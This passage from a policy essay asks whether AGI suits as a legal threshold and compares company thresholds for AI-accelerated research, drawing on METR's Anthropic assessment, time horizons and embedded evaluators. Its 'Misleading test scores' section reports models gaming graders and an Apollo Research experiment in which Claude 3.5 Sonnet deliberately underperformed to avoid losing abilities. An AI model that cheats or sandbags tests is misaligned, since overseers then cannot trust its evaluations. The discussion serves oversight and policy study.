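The main argument for such thresholds is that a system needs many abilities to be AGI but only a few to be dangerous. If AGI means matching skilled people at every cognitive task, a system can't be AGI until it can hack as well as a skilled person, and it could easily reach that level before it becomes AGI. Suppose AGI required ten abilities, including hacking, and AI systems gained them in random order. Hacking would arrive before AGI nine times in ten, because it would do so unless it was the last ability gained.

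The argument is weaker for definitions that require only most of the abilities. If six of the ten were enough and the abilities arrived in random order, hacking would come before AGI half the time and after it 40% of the time. In practice, hacking tends to come early because companies train their models heavily on programming, which also improves this skill. OpenAI restricted Astra because of its hacking skills a month before the company's president said it had reached AGI, a claim many experts still reject.

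Defenders of a broader threshold can reply that a list covers only the dangers somebody has thought of. The companies also disagree about what to list. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its framework tracks, and five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

Generality also lets a system combine abilities. A model that is fairly good at hacking, imitating voices on the phone and moving money between accounts, but below the threshold for each, might still carry out a whole fraud. A program that was better at hacking but could do nothing else could only begin it. A criminal using that program would need accomplices for the rest, and some of them might go to the police.

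The reply is right that no list will ever be complete, but an AGI threshold wouldn't solve that problem, because officials who learned that a model was AGI still wouldn't know which unlisted danger to look for. Companies should instead watch for anything that could quickly improve many abilities at once, including ones nobody has listed. AI that speeds up AI research could do that.

### How fast is too fast?

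Automated AI research is the threshold closest to AGI, because a researcher has to choose questions, write code, run experiments and notice when a result is wrong. The British bill would make work toward it a crime. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability.

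Anthropic's current policy took effect in July 2026 and has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. It is plausible that automated research is the cause, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

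OpenAI's 2025 framework sets a much higher threshold for speed. One sign of its critical level would be a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company whose rate of progress had tripled would therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold but still far from OpenAI's.

Sarma and colleagues suggest tracking the share of research that AI has substantially automated, and revising plans if it exceeds 50%. That share would be hard to measure, as their own report illustrates. Language models did most of the drafting, while people directed, checked and revised it. AI might have done nearly all the work if we count words, but much less than half if we count decisions.

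### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the acceleration from inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff reviewed the company's data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

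The team's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

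Anthropic's threshold of two lies near the middle of that range, so the data don't show whether the company has crossed it. The baseline is also debatable, and a faster one would produce a smaller multiple. Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, and METR warned that its own comparison period might have been unusually slow.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its previous level. This arguably falls short of Anthropic's threshold if AI alone must double the rate, but could meet it if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubling.

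An outsider could not have found the result from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only those models, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### Three answers from Anthropic

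Anthropic changed its own answer twice in three months. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was less definite. That version gave a central estimate a little under two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had also lowered its confidence in its August answer because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

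METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argued on November 6 that the company had already met it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

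The estimates had barely moved in the meantime. METR's 1.97 and 1.9 came from different indicators, but both were just under two. Anthropic's answer depended on whether it rounded the figure up and whether it counted what it expected to happen. The word "expects" lets a company act before the acceleration is complete, but it also makes the threshold harder to check, because nobody outside Anthropic can examine a forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet.

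### Why staff report much larger gains

Anthropic's employees report gains much larger than a doubling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. By the second quarter, engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code a day as before, though the company considers this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Cotra mentions informal reports of a twelvefold gain from newer internal models.

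These figures don't necessarily contradict METR's, because progress depends on more than research labour. Cotra assumes that models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to supply half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for anything from two to three times as fast.

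Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and compute to test their ideas. In a simple model that treats these as equally important,

$$\text{pace of discovery} = \sqrt{\text{research labour} \times \text{compute for experiments}}$$

If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive to sustain the doubling.

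The estimate depends heavily on the equation, which Cotra chose for its simplicity. Its agreement with staff reports is weak support, because people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with the tools. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

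### OpenAI's tasks and Google DeepMind's index

OpenAI measures success task by task. On November 18 it reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

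According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier reviewed the tasks that researchers gave to agents, estimated how long each would take a person, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may favour the kinds of work that AI does best. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they give agents harder work as the agents improve, so the success rate could stay flat even as the agents get better.

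Even an accurate success rate doesn't measure how much faster research is going. Suppose a project took 100 hours, half spent on tasks like these and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI did 46% of the tasks instantly, the project would take 77 hours, making it about 1.3 times as fast. If all 100 hours had gone to such tasks, it would be almost 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI similarly warns that the steps AI can't automate, along with compute, will increasingly limit progress.

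Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and investment.

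DeepMind and METR both relied on an index of capability, so their findings are the easiest to compare. The findings may differ simply because Anthropic has automated more of its research, but each also depends on a judgement about causes. METR ruled out faster growth in compute at Anthropic, while DeepMind gave compute as a reason for its best result. DeepMind's account may already be changing. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

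A regulator setting one limit for all three companies would first have to choose among these methods. A limit on the share of tasks completed might cover OpenAI, while a limit on the growth of an index might cover Anthropic but not Google DeepMind.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon does use the same tasks for every company's models. It is the length of task an AI agent can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long a human expert needs. Agents are usually several times faster than people, so the time horizon is not how long the agent works.

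METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

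$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and *b* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated in its May 2026 risk report that the best public models could complete tasks that take people about 12 hours with 50% success, and tasks that take about an hour and a half with 80% success. METR thought the companies' internal models could probably handle tasks of 16 hours or more at 50% success, and of three to four hours at 80%.

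A curve that passes through both published figures has a *b* of 2/3. On that curve, the agent has a 20% chance of completing a task that takes a person 96 hours, or twelve working days. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one well.

The success rate a regulator should use in a threshold depends on the harm. A hospital needs an agent that almost never fails, but a criminal may need only one success. An agent with a 20% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A threshold for misuse should therefore use a low success rate, because a threshold of 80% would miss this agent.

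The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, and METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. When it revised the tasks in January, METR (2026) acknowledged that few were hard enough for the newest models and that the choice of tasks affects the result. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* adds that the times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. One of RAND's suggested triggers, an agent that can complete software projects lasting several weeks, is therefore far beyond what METR's tasks can confirm.

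The tasks are also more clearly defined than ordinary work, with complete instructions and results that a computer can grade. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Its figures for how long people take are closer to what a new employee or a freelancer would need than to what someone who already knows the project would need.

### Misleading test scores

A model can also raise its score by cheating. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. A model that cheats might look able to automate research when it has only found a way to satisfy the grader.

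A safety threshold creates the opposite problem, because a model might do badly on purpose. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read that a high score in arithmetic would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. It then got many more problems wrong, although nobody had told it to. This was a much older model in an artificial setting, but the incentive would be the same in any test that triggers restrictions. Measures of a company's actual progress are less vulnerable to this, because it would be hard for a laboratory not to notice that a model was doing half of its research.

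### What embedded evaluators can check

Outside reviewers have found errors that readers of the companies' public reports could not. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary of the results counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

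METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. The July 2026 threshold for doubled progress covers the case METR described, so companies can improve their thresholds by revising them. But they can also raise a threshold just before a model reaches it, and no outsider has the power to stop them.

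For its November assessment, METR saw internal data, unpublished forecasts and results from unreleased models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

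According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the danger worse. METR could say that redactions had occurred and describe in general terms what was missing, such as estimates of progress in algorithms, but readers still have to trust METR for the central conclusion.

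Evaluators have since gained a more permanent place inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that will each work within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

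These arrangements improve the evidence, but each company still decides whom to admit. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, yet it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that public evidence about automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. OpenAI itself has called for a law requiring companies to track their progress publicly.

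As legal triggers, the companies' thresholds do well on risk relevance, because each names a way a model could cause serious harm. They meet the timing criterion when a company tests a model before release or acts before an expected acceleration happens. Repeatability varies, since outsiders with access to a model can rerun a hacking test but can't repeat a calculation based on redacted data. The thresholds fail on who decides, because each company writes its own and judges whether it has crossed them. They are also easy to game, because a company can rewrite them and a model with an incentive to underperform can score below its ability.

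Anthropic compares its resident evaluators to bank examiners. Bank examiners also keep most of what they learn confidential, but they report to a regulator that sees everything and can order the bank to change. A law could set up the same arrangement for AI evaluators, so that the officials who enforce the threshold could see a company's research methods while its competitors could not.
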